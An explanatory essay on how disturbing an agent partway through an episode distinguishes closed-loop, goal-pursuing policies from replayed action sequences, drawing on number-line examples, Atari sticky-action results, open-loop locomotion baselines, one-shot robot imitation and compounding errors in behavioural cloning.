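# Recovery from mid-episode disruptions as evidence that trained agents pursue goals by feedback

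## What a disruption in the middle of an episode can reveal

In a mid-episode disruption test, an experimenter changes something while an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, is partway through a task, and records whether the agent still succeeds. The test is meant to show whether the agent chooses each action based on what it observes at that moment or repeats a sequence of actions that happened to work in training. Without a disruption, the two can look exactly alike.

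In machine learning, a policy is the learned rule that picks the agent's next action from what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, trained either by reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward strengthens whatever worked, or by imitation, where the network learns to copy recorded demonstrations. The state is the whole situation at a given moment, including the positions and speeds of the agent and the objects. An observation may show only part of the state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a start state to success, failure or a time limit. The target is the set of states that the experimenter has chosen to count as success, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it.

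A Pearson control engineering textbook calls a controller open-loop if it computes its action without measuring the quantity it controls, and closed-loop if it measures that quantity and uses the measurement to compute its action. A toaster on a timer is open-loop because it heats for two minutes whether the bread is fresh or frozen. A thermostat is closed-loop because it uses the temperature it measures to control the heating. In the pure open-loop case, called replay, a trained agent executes a fixed sequence of actions without using new observations. A closed-loop agent chooses each action from its current observation, so it can correct errors.

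A neural network that receives an observation at every step, such as a camera image, can still ignore it and replay a fixed sequence of actions. If every training episode begins the same way and the world always responds the same way, the step count alone determines the right action, and training gives the network no particular reason to use anything else.

### An agent on a line

Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a number line, the target is 10, and the agent normally moves one unit per step. Without a disruption, it arrives on step ten. Now suppose that after step five, when the agent is at 5, an experimenter pushes it back to 2.

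An agent that replays ten rightward moves has five left after the push. It makes them and stops at 7, short of the goal by the same three units it was pushed.

A policy that steps towards 10 from any position is at 3 after step six, at 7 after step ten, and at 10 after step thirteen. Its positions match the replay's up to step ten. With a ten-step limit, an experimenter would therefore score both agents as failures and might conclude, wrongly, that neither corrects for the push. The push delays arrival by three steps, so the limit has to be at least thirteen steps.

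Another kind of agent, a route tracker, stores a timetable (be at 1 after step one, at 2 after step two) and uses feedback to get back to it. If the agent may take larger steps when it falls behind, it moves from 2 to 6 on step six and reaches 10 on step ten. With a limit of two units a step, it moves through 4 and 6 to 8, and is back on schedule at step eight. Either way it meets the ten-step deadline and looks better than the policy that steps towards 10. It is also closed-loop in the full engineering sense, because it is a servo system whose reference signal is the timetable. Pearson's textbook distinguishes servo systems, which follow a reference signal, from regulators, which hold an output steady against unknown disturbances. A lecture from the University of Illinois, *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Control*, also lists tracking a reference and rejecting disturbances as separate requirements.

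The experimenter can test whether a policy uses the target's observed position by moving the target to 14 at the moment of the push. The tracker stops at 10 because its timetable ends there. A policy with 10 built into its rule also stops at 10. A policy that reads the target's position from its observations goes on to 14 and arrives on step seventeen.

| Agent | Pushed from 5 to 2, target stays at 10 | Pushed from 5 to 2, target moves to 14 |
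|---|---|---|
| Replays ten moves | stops at 7, step 10 | stops at 7, step 10 |
| Steps towards 10 | reaches 10, step 13 | stops at 10, step 13 |
| Tracks a timetable, larger steps allowed | reaches 10, step 10 | stops at 10, step 10 |
| Reads the target and steps towards it | reaches 10, step 13 | reaches 14, step 17 |

The direction of the push also matters. If the experimenter leaves the target at 10 and pushes the agent forward from 5 to 12, the replay continues to 17. The policy that steps towards 10 turns round and arrives on step seven. The tracker jumps from 12 back to 6, passing over the target, and then walks up to 10 on schedule. A push backwards along the agent's route is about the least informative, because replaying and correcting produce the same move for several steps.

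Recovery means reaching the target after a disruption that would have caused failure without a corrective response. A push doesn't always make correction necessary. For example, if there is a wall at 10 and the replay makes twenty rightward moves instead of ten, it will still end at 10 after the push to 2, because the wall stops it there. As a control, the experimenter can apply the same push to a bare replay of the agent's actions and check that the replay fails. Such comparisons work best with matched runs, which are identical up to a chosen moment, so that the experimenter can attribute any later difference to the disruption.

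### Disturbing the state, the observations or the rules

Both the push and the relocated target change only the state. *MAP* (2026), a paper on agents that explore an environment before acting in it, describes a disruption of this sort, in which the experimenters move the target objects at a randomly sampled step during the task. They record how often the agent still succeeds, whether it searches again instead of repeating invalid actions at the old location, and how many steps pass between the move and the end of the episode. On the line, the policy that steps towards 10 would take eight steps from the push to the end of the episode, compared with five from the same point without the push.

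Other experiments corrupt what the agent sees. *Same World, Differently Given* (2026) distorts an agent's view of a grid for windows of 15 steps, making cells on its left look less noisy than they are and cells on its right look noisier. The grid and the rules by which its noise changes stay the same. Failure under false observations can be a sign that the agent was using its observations, whereas failure after a push suggests that it was not. Suppose the position sensor in the line example reads three units too low from step five onwards. The policy that steps towards 10 walks to 13, where the sensor reads 10, and stops there. The replay ignores the sensor and arrives at 10 on time.

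The experimenter can also change the rules of the environment and leave them changed. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) does this in the building game Minecraft by replacing an item that a goal item requires, or by changing the valid action from crafting to mining or smelting. The equivalent on the line would be to reverse the controls, so that a command to step right moves the agent left. The policy that steps towards 10 would then move away from it indefinitely, with each correction making the error larger. Its feedback would still work, but it can't learn a new rule partway through an episode, an ability that feedback doesn't require.

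Recovery, as used here, concerns disruptions that change the agent's state but leave its senses and the rules of its world as they were. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) tests a wider range of disruptions, including forces of 5 and 10 newtons on an agent's torso, random noise of 1 or 3 per cent on its observations, and gravity at 110 per cent of normal. The paper groups the forces with the gravity change, as variations in the environment, and the observation noise with noise on the agent's actions, as degradations of the agent. That may suit its purposes, but judging recovery requires separating brief forces from the gravity change. A brief shove leaves the agent in a new state under the same physics, while heavier gravity alters the effect of every later action. The boundary is blurry, since a force that never lets up is in effect a new rule.

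### Why recovery has counted as a mark of goals

The link between correction and goals is older than machine learning. In 1943, in early work on what became cybernetics, Arturo Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that all goal-directed behaviour depends on negative feedback. The philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and Ernest Nagel, in the 1970s, developed similar accounts of goal-directedness. According to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Sommerhoff wanted an account that applied equally to people, organisms incapable of intentions and inanimate systems. Nagel shared that aim, so he rejected the view that a goal requires a mental representation, which could not explain how a tadpole's development into a frog is goal-directed. He also rejected the view that a goal-directed process is one that follows an internal program, arguing that people reliably judge which processes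 have goals without observing any program. Okasha thinks this last argument confuses what makes something goal-directed with how an observer can tell, and he seems right. The same confusion is easy to make with trained agents, because their behaviour is much easier to examine than their internals.

Nagel identified goal-directedness with two properties of a system, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the ability to reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points. Persistence is the tendency to keep heading for the goal despite disturbances, because changes inside the system compensate for them. His standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it. A marble in a bowl also seems to have both properties, and Bedau's *Goal-directed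 systems and the good* treats such cases as refuting the whole approach.

On the line, varying the start position tests plasticity and the push tests persistence. The two tests are equivalent for a policy that uses only its current position, because being at 2 after a push is the same as starting at 2. They differ once the agent has a memory or a clock. When the route tracker is pushed to 2 after step five, its scheduled position conflicts with its actual one, and no fresh start would have produced that conflict. This is the main reason for disturbing an agent partway through an episode instead of starting it somewhere new.

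Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both properties into numbers, using a line with unit steps much like the one above. Their measure of persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the agent closer to the goal, and R is the share of moves that would do so by chance. On an open line R is one half, so a random walker scores about 0 and an agent that heads straight for the goal scores 1. For plasticity they plot the length of the path against the starting distance, fit a straight line, and take one divided by its slope. When they measured *E. coli* bacteria moving up a chemical gradient, persistence was around 0.04 over most of the channel, which means that about 52 moves in every 100 went the right way. Few people would have guessed that so slight a bias lies behind a standard example of goal-directed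 movement, and it supports their view that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

The persistence score also depends heavily on the choice of disruption. After the push from 5 to 2, all five of the replay's remaining moves bring it closer to 10, so it scores a perfect 1 even though it stops at 7. After the push to 12, it scores −1. Lee and McShea intend the measure for many trajectories together, and they say it cannot be used to determine whether a system is goal-directed at all. Their verbal definition is also ambiguous. They describe persistence as a tendency to return to a trajectory after a perturbation, which the route tracker does, but their formula counts movement towards the goal. The two differ when the tracker returns to its route by jumping backwards over the target.

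More recently, *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) made recovery part of the definition of optimization in general. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something perturbs it along the way. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce an error function. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still converges to the same answer, whereas overwriting a variable in most software produces a crash or a wrong result. A satellite in orbit doesn't meet the definition, because a nudge moves it into a different orbit and it has no tendency to return. The replaying agent is like the satellite, since it stays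 displaced until the end of the episode.

Flint stresses that every basin has limits. The square-root program's basin is smaller than the full set of numbers the computer can represent, which is what Flint takes it to be, because the error function has a second minimum at minus the square root of two. Overwriting the guess with −1 sends the program there. A claim that a system recovers therefore holds only for some range of disruptions. Flint's self-driving car may recover from being moved to another part of the road but not from a change to the memory that holds its code. A trained policy may recover from a push to 2 but not from a push to −40, particularly if it learned by imitation and small errors carry it steadily further from anything in its demonstrations.

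Flint's definition concerns the behaviour of the agent and its surroundings together, while a well-known alternative concerns what happens inside the agent. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They hold that behaviour alone never settles whether a system is an optimizer. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that this leaves out thermostats, plants and probably guided missiles, all of which steer by feedback without searching. In the example of the line, an agent can meet either definition without meeting the other. An agent that follows the rule "step right if below 10, left if above" recovers from any push without searching. A planner that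 searches through every ten-move sequence at the outset, picks the best and then executes it without checking its position is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but the push leaves it at 7. Recovery is therefore evidence about feedback and only indirectly, if at all, about search. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behavioural or internal methods can measure goal-directedness objectively.

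### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who reports that an agent recovered may mean that the agent responds to its state, that it returns to the target, or that it pursues the target by whatever route is open. Each later claim includes the one before it and needs more evidence.

If an agent's actions differ between matched runs with and without the disruption, that is enough to show that it responds to its state, even if it doesn't succeed. An agent that froze after every push would meet this test. The difference may take time to appear. After the push from 5 to 2, the policy that steps towards 10 keeps stepping right, as it would have without the push. Its actions in the two runs first differ at step eleven, when the undisturbed agent has already stopped and the pushed agent is still stepping right.

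The agent returns to the target if it ends up there after some range of disruptions, provided that the control replay fails and the deadline is long enough. The route tracker and the policy with 10 built into its rule both pass this test as long as the target doesn't move. Passing may be enough for many practical purposes, but it doesn't show whether the agent is following the target or a path that happens to end there.

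William James made the last claim in his *Principles of Psychology*, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever without passing round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet if nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James writes that "With the filings the path is fixed", whereas for the lover the end is fixed and the path can vary without limit. Flint's essay gives a modern example. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley by itself, but if a barrier blocks its path, a robot with the goal of getting it there has to lift it over.

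A bare line cannot test this, because it has only one route, but a wider strip with a wall across most of it at 8 can. The policy that steps towards 10 walks up to the wall and stays there, like the filings, although it recovered from every push along the line. The policy that reads the target's position would do the same if it only reduces the distance at each step. To get round the wall, an agent has to move sideways for a while, getting no closer to the target or even moving further away. Evidence for the strongest claim therefore has to come from disruptions that make the usual correction useless, such as a blocked path, a missing tool or a target that is no longer where the route leads. Even then, the evidence supports the claim only for obstacles like those tested, because an experiment can cover only a few of the indefinitely many situations that "whatever route is open" includes.

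## Fixed action sequences that score well until they are disturbed

The replaying agent on the number line is an invented example, but researchers have built real agents that work the same way, and some score very well. The best known play Atari 2600 games in the Arcade Learning Environment, software for training agents on dozens of the console's games and comparing their results. It starts a game in the same state every time, and in almost every game the agent's actions alone determine everything that happens after that. An agent that repeats the same actions on the same frames therefore gets the same score every time, even if it ignores the screen.

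*The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains why people who played these games on the original console found them less predictable. Programmers commonly used a random number generator with a fixed starting value and drew from it once per frame, even during the title screen. A person waits an arbitrary time before playing, which leaves the generator in an arbitrary state. But a program that always starts on the same frame gets the same supposedly random events each time.

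### How the Brute finds a sequence

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) studies an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits only this determinism. The Brute stores a tree whose nodes are histories from earlier episodes. A history is the complete list of actions and observations since the start of an episode. Each node has one branch for each action the Brute has tried there, labelled with the reward that followed. One try per branch is enough, because a second try would turn out the same in a deterministic game.

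When an episode ends, the Brute works back from the last node to the first and updates its estimate of the total reward available from each point onwards:

q(h, a) = r + max_b q(h′, b)

Here r is the reward for taking action a after history h, h′ is the longer history that results, and b ranges over the possible next actions. Actions the Brute has never tried count as minus infinity, so the estimate is always a total that some past episode reached.

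Suppose the first episode scores 300 points. In the second, a random action at step 40 opens a new branch that ends with 500, so the Brute takes that branch from then on. In the third, a random action at step 60 leads to a score of 350, so the Brute keeps the 500-point route. The Brute repeats the best sequence it has found except for these rare random actions, which become rarer at nodes it has visited often.

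Concentrating on one promising route keeps a search for action sequences manageable. *Frog Soup* (2025), a paper on agents for the game Frogger, describes a search that instead copied the game at every frame and explored each of five actions. Getting one block further across the water, for a score of 9, took at least 1,320 additional simulation steps and 23 minutes. The search for a score of 10 ran out of memory.

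In 2015 some of the Brute's inventors reported that it outscored the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games. The 2017 comparison used a different protocol and gave every algorithm 50 million frames of play. The Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, about twice the 3,501 of DQN, a neural network that estimates from the screen how much future reward each action will bring. It also outscored DQN in Space Invaders, but it scored lower than DQN in Seaquest and Beam Rider and hardly scored at all in Freeway.

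*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes Go-Explore, a later search method that saves game states, reloads promising ones, tries random actions from there, and keeps the best action sequence leading to each kind of state. It found sequences that beat the human benchmark in all 55 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, long one of the hardest games for learning algorithms, the sequences reached 24,758 points, against a human average of 4,753. An agent that replayed them without seeing the screen would get the same scores, so a high score in a deterministic game is no evidence that the agent uses feedback.

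### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to separate memorised sequences from policies that respond to the game. At every step, the environment executes the agent's chosen action with probability 1 − ς and repeats the previous action with probability ς, which they set to 0.25. They preferred this to substituting random actions because in a game such as Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong jump over the edge loses a life.

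The size of the disturbance follows from the definition. Suppose the agent switches from left to right and keeps choosing right. For the switch to take effect exactly k steps late, the environment has to repeat left k times, each time with probability ς, and then execute right, with probability 1 − ς:

P(delay = k) = ς^k (1 − ς)

With ς at 0.25, the switch is immediate 75 per cent of the time, one step late 18.75 per cent of the time and two steps late 4.7 per cent of the time. The average delay is a third of a step. The 2017 preprint gives the probability of a k-step delay as (1 − ς)^k ς, which appears to swap the terms. That formula would make a quarter of switches immediate and raise the average delay to three steps. This contradicts the paper's statement that an action has a 25 per cent chance of not happening right away.

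An agent that replays 100 actions, each different from the one before, executes the exact sequence only if all 100 switches are immediate. The probability of that is 0.75^100, or about one in three trillion.

A slipped action does not necessarily ruin the score, though. In these experiments each decision lasted five frames and the environment applied the stickiness frame by frame, so an action disappeared completely only if the previous action was repeated on all five frames, about once in a thousand decisions. A replay mostly loses its timing, and some replays don't lose even that. Hausknecht and Stone point out, in a footnote about an earlier version of the method, that repeating actions has no effect on a policy that only ever selects one. The replay of ten rightward moves on the number line is such a policy, apart from its first step, so sticky actions would hardly affect it, although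 a single push makes it fail.

The table gives average scores without and then with sticky actions. Sarsa is a learning algorithm that, in this version, estimates each action's value from a fixed set of visual features.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
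| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96 per cent of its score in Asterix, 90 per cent in Space Invaders and 87 per cent in Seaquest. DQN lost 11 per cent in Asterix and gained slightly in the other two, but these changes were all within the spread between its training runs. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions had a substantial impact only on the Brute. This slightly understates the effect on Sarsa, which lost almost a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders, though the Brute lost far more.

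Each algorithm learned under the same conditions in which it was scored, so these figures don't show what happens when someone disturbs a trained agent. The Brute had 50 million frames to find something that works with sticky actions. It failed because slipped actions keep leading to histories that are not in its tree, where every action has a value of minus infinity and the tie-breaking rule picks one at random. Much of its low score therefore reflects a failure to learn, rather than a good sequence failing when disturbed.

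Hausknecht and Stone had already run a more direct experiment, comparing two agents whose neural networks were produced by evolution. One had evolved on fully deterministic games, and the other on the same games with a 0.5 per cent chance on each frame that a random action would replace its choice. The second agent scored lower on undisturbed games, as one would expect if the first was exploiting exact repetition.

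They then disturbed both agents in 61 games. Random actions badly hurt the memorising agent's scores even at a rate of 0.5 per cent, or about 90 random actions in a five-minute game of 18,000 frames. Randomly repeating the previous action, the forerunner of sticky actions, hurt its scores just as much but had very little effect on the other agent. The paper gives only pooled scores from a single evaluation of each game, so the pattern is more reliable than the effect sizes. Still, adding a random action on one frame in 200 during training seems to have been enough for a method that otherwise produced memorisers to produce networks that cope with disturbance.

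Ecoffet and colleagues deliberately added randomness, including sticky actions, when they trained neural networks with their brittle sequences as demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the resulting policies averaged 43,791 points, well above the sequences they learned from. In Gravitar, they scored 7,588, below the sequences' 13,385.

If an agent keeps its score under sticky actions, it is not relying on a long, exactly timed sequence, but we can conclude little else. A route tracker could also keep its score by using feedback to get back on schedule after each slip, and so could a policy that has learned a separate reaction to each common kind of slip. If sticky actions were on throughout training, the agent learned the game with them included, and the states they lead to are familiar.

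Sticky actions also disturb only part of the game. *STORI* (2025), which classifies kinds of randomness in game environments, treats them as randomness that affects only what the agent's actions can influence. An enemy that moves on a fixed schedule regardless of the player still keeps to that schedule. An agent could therefore track its own position but still use elapsed time to plan its moves around the enemy.

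### Random starts and current practice

A gentler precaution is to make the agent wait a random number of frames before playing. This defeats an agent that replays a single fixed sequence, but the game is still deterministic after the wait. A wait of up to 30 frames gives at most 31 different starts, and an agent can memorise a sequence for each. It then needs its observations only once, to identify the start. Machado and colleagues list random waits and starts drawn from human play as methods under which algorithms like the Brute still do well.

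Hausknecht and Stone, on the other hand, found that random waits of up to 499 frames changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. The two findings are compatible because their agent had evolved with a single start, so any wait was new to it, whereas an agent that trains with random waits can learn how to act after each one. The waits also hurt the agent that had evolved with random actions, which suggests that its feedback worked mainly near states it had encountered during evolution.

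Nine years after the 2017 paper, sticky actions are common but far from universal. According to Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the documentation for the current Arcade Learning Environment, agents can reach state-of-the-art scores by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Yet the Arcade Learning Environment now registers two versions of each game, and the one the documentation calls the most popular has no sticky actions. The other has them at 25 per cent. A faster interface dates from April 2025, according to Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*. It has sticky actions off by default and, according to Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, adds up to 30 idle frames at the start. EnvPool, another interface to the same games, also has sticky actions off by default.

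Published experiments are just as mixed in their use of sticky actions. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports results on 57 games with them. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes runs of Pong and Freeway both with and without them, and notes beside some of the runs without them that the opponent in Pong or the ball in Breakout is reactive. If this is meant as a safeguard against memorisation, it is a weak one, because a reactive opponent in a deterministic game still responds to the same moves in the same way. Readers can infer little about feedback from an Atari score unless they know whether sticky actions were used.

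Some newer games vary enough to disturb a fixed action sequence without any intervention from researchers. *DSLE* (2026) turns boss fights from the game *Dark Souls* into a training environment. The researchers started ten runs from the same saved state and repeated the same four actions in each for up to 200 steps: attack, move forward, attack, roll forward. The runs diverged at step 12 and ended anywhere between steps 134 and 200. A replay could still exploit the predictable opening, such as the boss's entrance, but the rest of the fight could differ from run to run.

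### Walking by the clock

In Atari a replay works because nothing disturbs it. A walking robot can get away with replay for another reason, which is that its body and its joints absorb some of the disturbance. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, drive each joint with an oscillator that ignores the robot's state:

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

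Here qᵢ is the oscillator's target angle for joint i at time t. The amplitude aᵢ sets how far the joint swings, the offset bᵢ sets the middle of the swing, and φᵢ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one constant rate, ω_swing, while the sine is positive and at another, ω_stance, the rest of the time, so a leg can swing forward at one speed and push back at another. The equation has no term for the state of the body or the ground, so a computer could calculate every target angle before the robot moves. An optimiser tunes the parameters, about a dozen per robot, using only the total reward from each episode.

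Raffin and colleagues compared the oscillators with several learning algorithms on five standard simulated bodies. The algorithms included PPO and SAC, two widely used reinforcement learning methods that train neural networks to choose actions from sensor readings. Each method had a million steps of experience, and the table gives mean scores.

| Body | Oscillators | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
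| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

The oscillators beat PPO on three of the five bodies and SAC only on Swimmer. PPO's score and margin of error are identical for Hopper and Walker, so one of the two entries may be a copying mistake. Some of these tasks also pay a bonus for staying upright, so a body can get a middling score without walking much. Even so, it's surprising that a few sine waves can keep a one-legged or two-legged body going at all, and Raffin and colleagues say they didn't expect it for Hopper or Walker either.

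They then disturbed the simulated robots with 5-newton pushes in random directions, at random moments, about 50 times per episode. The pushes were the only disturbance in this set of tests that lowered the oscillators' scores. The oscillators cannot respond to a push, so if the robot falls over, they keep sending the same movement commands to its legs.

Sensor failures had the opposite pattern. When the researchers fixed one sensor reading at zero, or at a constant value of five, the oscillators performed exactly as before, while SAC's scores fell sharply. A second SAC policy, trained with noise on that sensor, was much less affected. Raffin and colleagues infer that it had learned to ignore the sensor, and that the sensor was never essential for walking. The first policy was therefore responding to its observations, which is the weakest claim someone might make about an agent that recovers.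 But its response to this sensor did nothing useful and made the policy fragile.

One comparison used a real four-legged robot about the size of a cat. In simulation, SAC's policy, which uses feedback, reached 0.81 metres per second, and the oscillators, which do not, reached 0.55. On the real robot, SAC's policy reached only 0.04, a loss of 95 per cent, while the oscillators reached 0.36, a loss of about a third. Anyone who took robustness as a sign of feedback would have wrongly concluded that the oscillators were the closed-loop controller.

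SAC's policy failed because it sent rapid, jerky commands that the simulated motors could follow but the real ones could not. This shows that a policy can have feedback and still fail to cope with a changed world. It doesn't show that feedback in general transfers badly to real robots, because Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedy of varying the simulation during training.

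### Which layer is open-loop

The oscillators only request joint angles. In simulation a second controller turns each request into a motor torque:

torque = k_p (requested angle − measured angle) − k_d (measured joint speed)

The first term pulls the joint towards the requested angle, with more force the further away the joint is, and the second damps the movement. Both use measurements, so this controller is closed-loop. It is a route tracker whose timetable is the sine wave. If something knocks a knee out of position, the controller brings it back, but no part of the system measures whether the whole body is tipping over. Raffin and colleagues treat the joint controllers as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with them. They also observe that the torques look periodic and suggest that more oscillators might replace the joint controllers, though they have not tried this.

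Whether the system is "open-loop" therefore depends on which layer is meant. The oscillators use no feedback, while the joints beneath them use feedback to control their own angles. Below the joints, the body has passive stability, which shrinks a deviation without sensing it, much as the sides of a bowl return a marble to the bottom. When a push gives a swimming robot some sideways speed, drag from the water slows the drift while the robot continues the same stroke. A four-legged robot that a push tilts slightly will drop back onto its feet as long as its weight still lies between them. The real quadruped also has springs between its motors and its legs, which give way under a load and return when the load is gone.

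The reward in these tasks also favours replay. It depends largely on forward speed, so a robot that is pushed backward but stays on its feet loses only the distance of the push. On the number line, the same kind of loss left the replay three units short of its target, but a walking task has no target position.

Applying the same push to a bare replay is harder to interpret as a control test for a walking robot, because the replayed actions could be either the requested joint angles or the torques. Replaying the angles leaves the joint controllers working, whereas replaying the torques leaves only the body's passive mechanics. If the robot stays up under the replayed angles but falls under the replayed torques, the joint controllers made the correction, not the policy. Only a recovery that neither replay reproduces is evidence of feedback in the policy itself.

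### Replayed demonstrations

Robot arms can also succeed by replaying recorded movements, even on tasks that seem to need constant monitoring. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) taught an arm 1,000 everyday tasks, such as opening, wiping, scooping and inserting, from one human demonstration each. Their system, MT3, first picks the stored demonstration that best matches the instruction and the object's shape and position, as seen by the camera. It then estimates how the object's position differs from that in the demonstration and moves the gripper to the corresponding starting point. From there it replays the recorded gripper velocities without using the camera again.

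MT3 succeeded in 78.25 per cent of attempts on the 1,000 tasks and in 68 per cent on 100 further tasks with objects it had no demonstration for. In a smaller controlled comparison, MT3 with three demonstrations per task beat every alternative, even when the alternatives had 50. One alternative was a single neural network that learned to copy the entire movement from camera data. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect such a network to overtake MT3 once it has enough demonstrations, because its results were still improving quickly when MT3's had levelled off. With little data, though, replay worked better, which weakens the case for treating success at varied manipulation tasks as a sign of closed-loop control.

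On the number line, MT3 would correspond to an agent that reads the target's position once, before setting off, and then replays the right number of steps. It would reach a target at 14 as easily as one at 10, as long as nobody moved the target after the first step. In the large evaluation, the researchers placed objects at random and rotated them by up to 45 degrees, and MT3 coped with most of this variation. Nagel calls this ability to reach the goal from different starting points plasticity. The replay phase has no persistence of its own, because nothing in it could detect a disturbance.

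Success depended mainly on how much error a task allowed. Wiping, stirring, placing and grasping consistently succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, since a centimetre either way rarely matters. Inserting a plug or hanging up a small key requires millimetre precision, and a small error in the initial alignment persisted to the end. Folding fabric often failed because the right movement depends on how the cloth has just behaved. Dreczkowski and colleagues also rule out tasks such as turning an object by repeated pushes, where each push must depend on the result of the last.

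Dreczkowski and colleagues attribute 22.3 per cent of the failures to choosing the wrong demonstration, 19.5 per cent to picking out the object incorrectly in the image and 23.9 per cent to misjudging its position. About two-thirds of the failures thus began before the replay did. Another 20.2 per cent came from tasks in which the gripper already held an object, often at a slightly different angle than in the demonstration. They attribute these failures to the replay, which carries any initial difference through the whole movement. A controller that kept using the camera might have corrected some of the misjudged positions on the way, so part of that 23.9 per cent is arguably due to replay as well.

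The researchers also kept obstacles out of the arm's path, because they expected the replay to run straight into them.

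## Why agents trained by imitation drift off course

MT3 stopped using its camera once the replay began, but most robots that learn by imitation keep using theirs as they act. They usually learn by behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning applied to actions. A demonstrator, often a person operating the robot remotely, performs the task many times while software records the robot's observations and the demonstrator's actions. Training then adjusts a neural network until it outputs the recorded action for each recorded observation.

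A cloned policy reads a new observation at every decision, so it is closed-loop in form. Whether it corrects errors depends on whether the recordings contain corrections, which a good demonstrator rarely needs to make. Suppose the demonstrator in the number-line task always walks from 0 to 10 and stops there. The recordings contain a rightward step at each position from 0 to 9 and a stop at 10. If an experimenter pushes the clone from 5 back to 2, it steps right, because the demonstrator stepped right at 2. If the experimenter pushes it to 12, where the demonstrator never went, the network still outputs an action. But it has never seen an example of a leftward step, so it will probably stay at 12 or keep walking right.

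With continuous movements, a clone can even make its errors worse. Suppose an arm should follow a straight path, and a policy turns a deviation d into (1 + k)d by the next step. A demonstrator who removes half of any deviation at each step has k = −0.5. But if the demonstrator never strays from the path, d is zero in every recording, and every value of k fits the data perfectly. A clone that learns k = 0.1 would turn a deviation of 1 millimetre into 117 millimetres within 50 steps, whereas the demonstrator would shrink it to less than a thousandth of a millimetre within ten.

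Accuracy on recorded data can therefore be a poor guide to how a policy behaves when it is in control. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) give an example in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. They tested OpenVLA and a variant of it, both vision-language-action models (robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements). The models looked promising on recorded data but were unstable on a real UR5e arm. This isn't clean evidence that missing corrections caused the instability, because they also blame mismatched coordinate conventions, timing and image processing.

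### How mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total penalty for a clone's mistakes can grow with the square of the episode's length. Let an episode last T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's in the states the expert visits, and assume for now that ε is the same at every step.

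Until the clone makes its first mistake, it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still among the expert's states and its error rate is still ε. After that it may be anywhere, and ε no longer applies. The derivation therefore assumes the worst, which is a cost of 1 for every step from the mistake to the end of the episode. A first mistake at step t then costs at most T − t + 1, and its probability is at most ε. Adding up over all the steps gives

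extra cost ≤ ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, this comes to 50.5, of which the leading term, εT²/2, contributes 50.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the bound as T²ε, which is 100 in this example. The difference arises because its ε is an average over the episode, and the mistakes may all come early. A policy that always errs on step one and never again has an average error rate of 1 in 100, but if it cannot recover, it is off course for all 100 steps.

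When the error rate is steady and there is no way back, the expected cost can be calculated exactly. The probability that the clone has made a mistake by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and from then on every step costs 1, so

expected cost = Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^t], for t from 1 to T

The expected cost in the example is about 37. The bound is higher because it keeps adding the full ε at late steps, even though many episodes have already gone wrong by then. The quadratic growth is clearest when mistakes are rare. At an error rate of 0.001, doubling the episode from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the expected cost, from 4.9 to 18.8.

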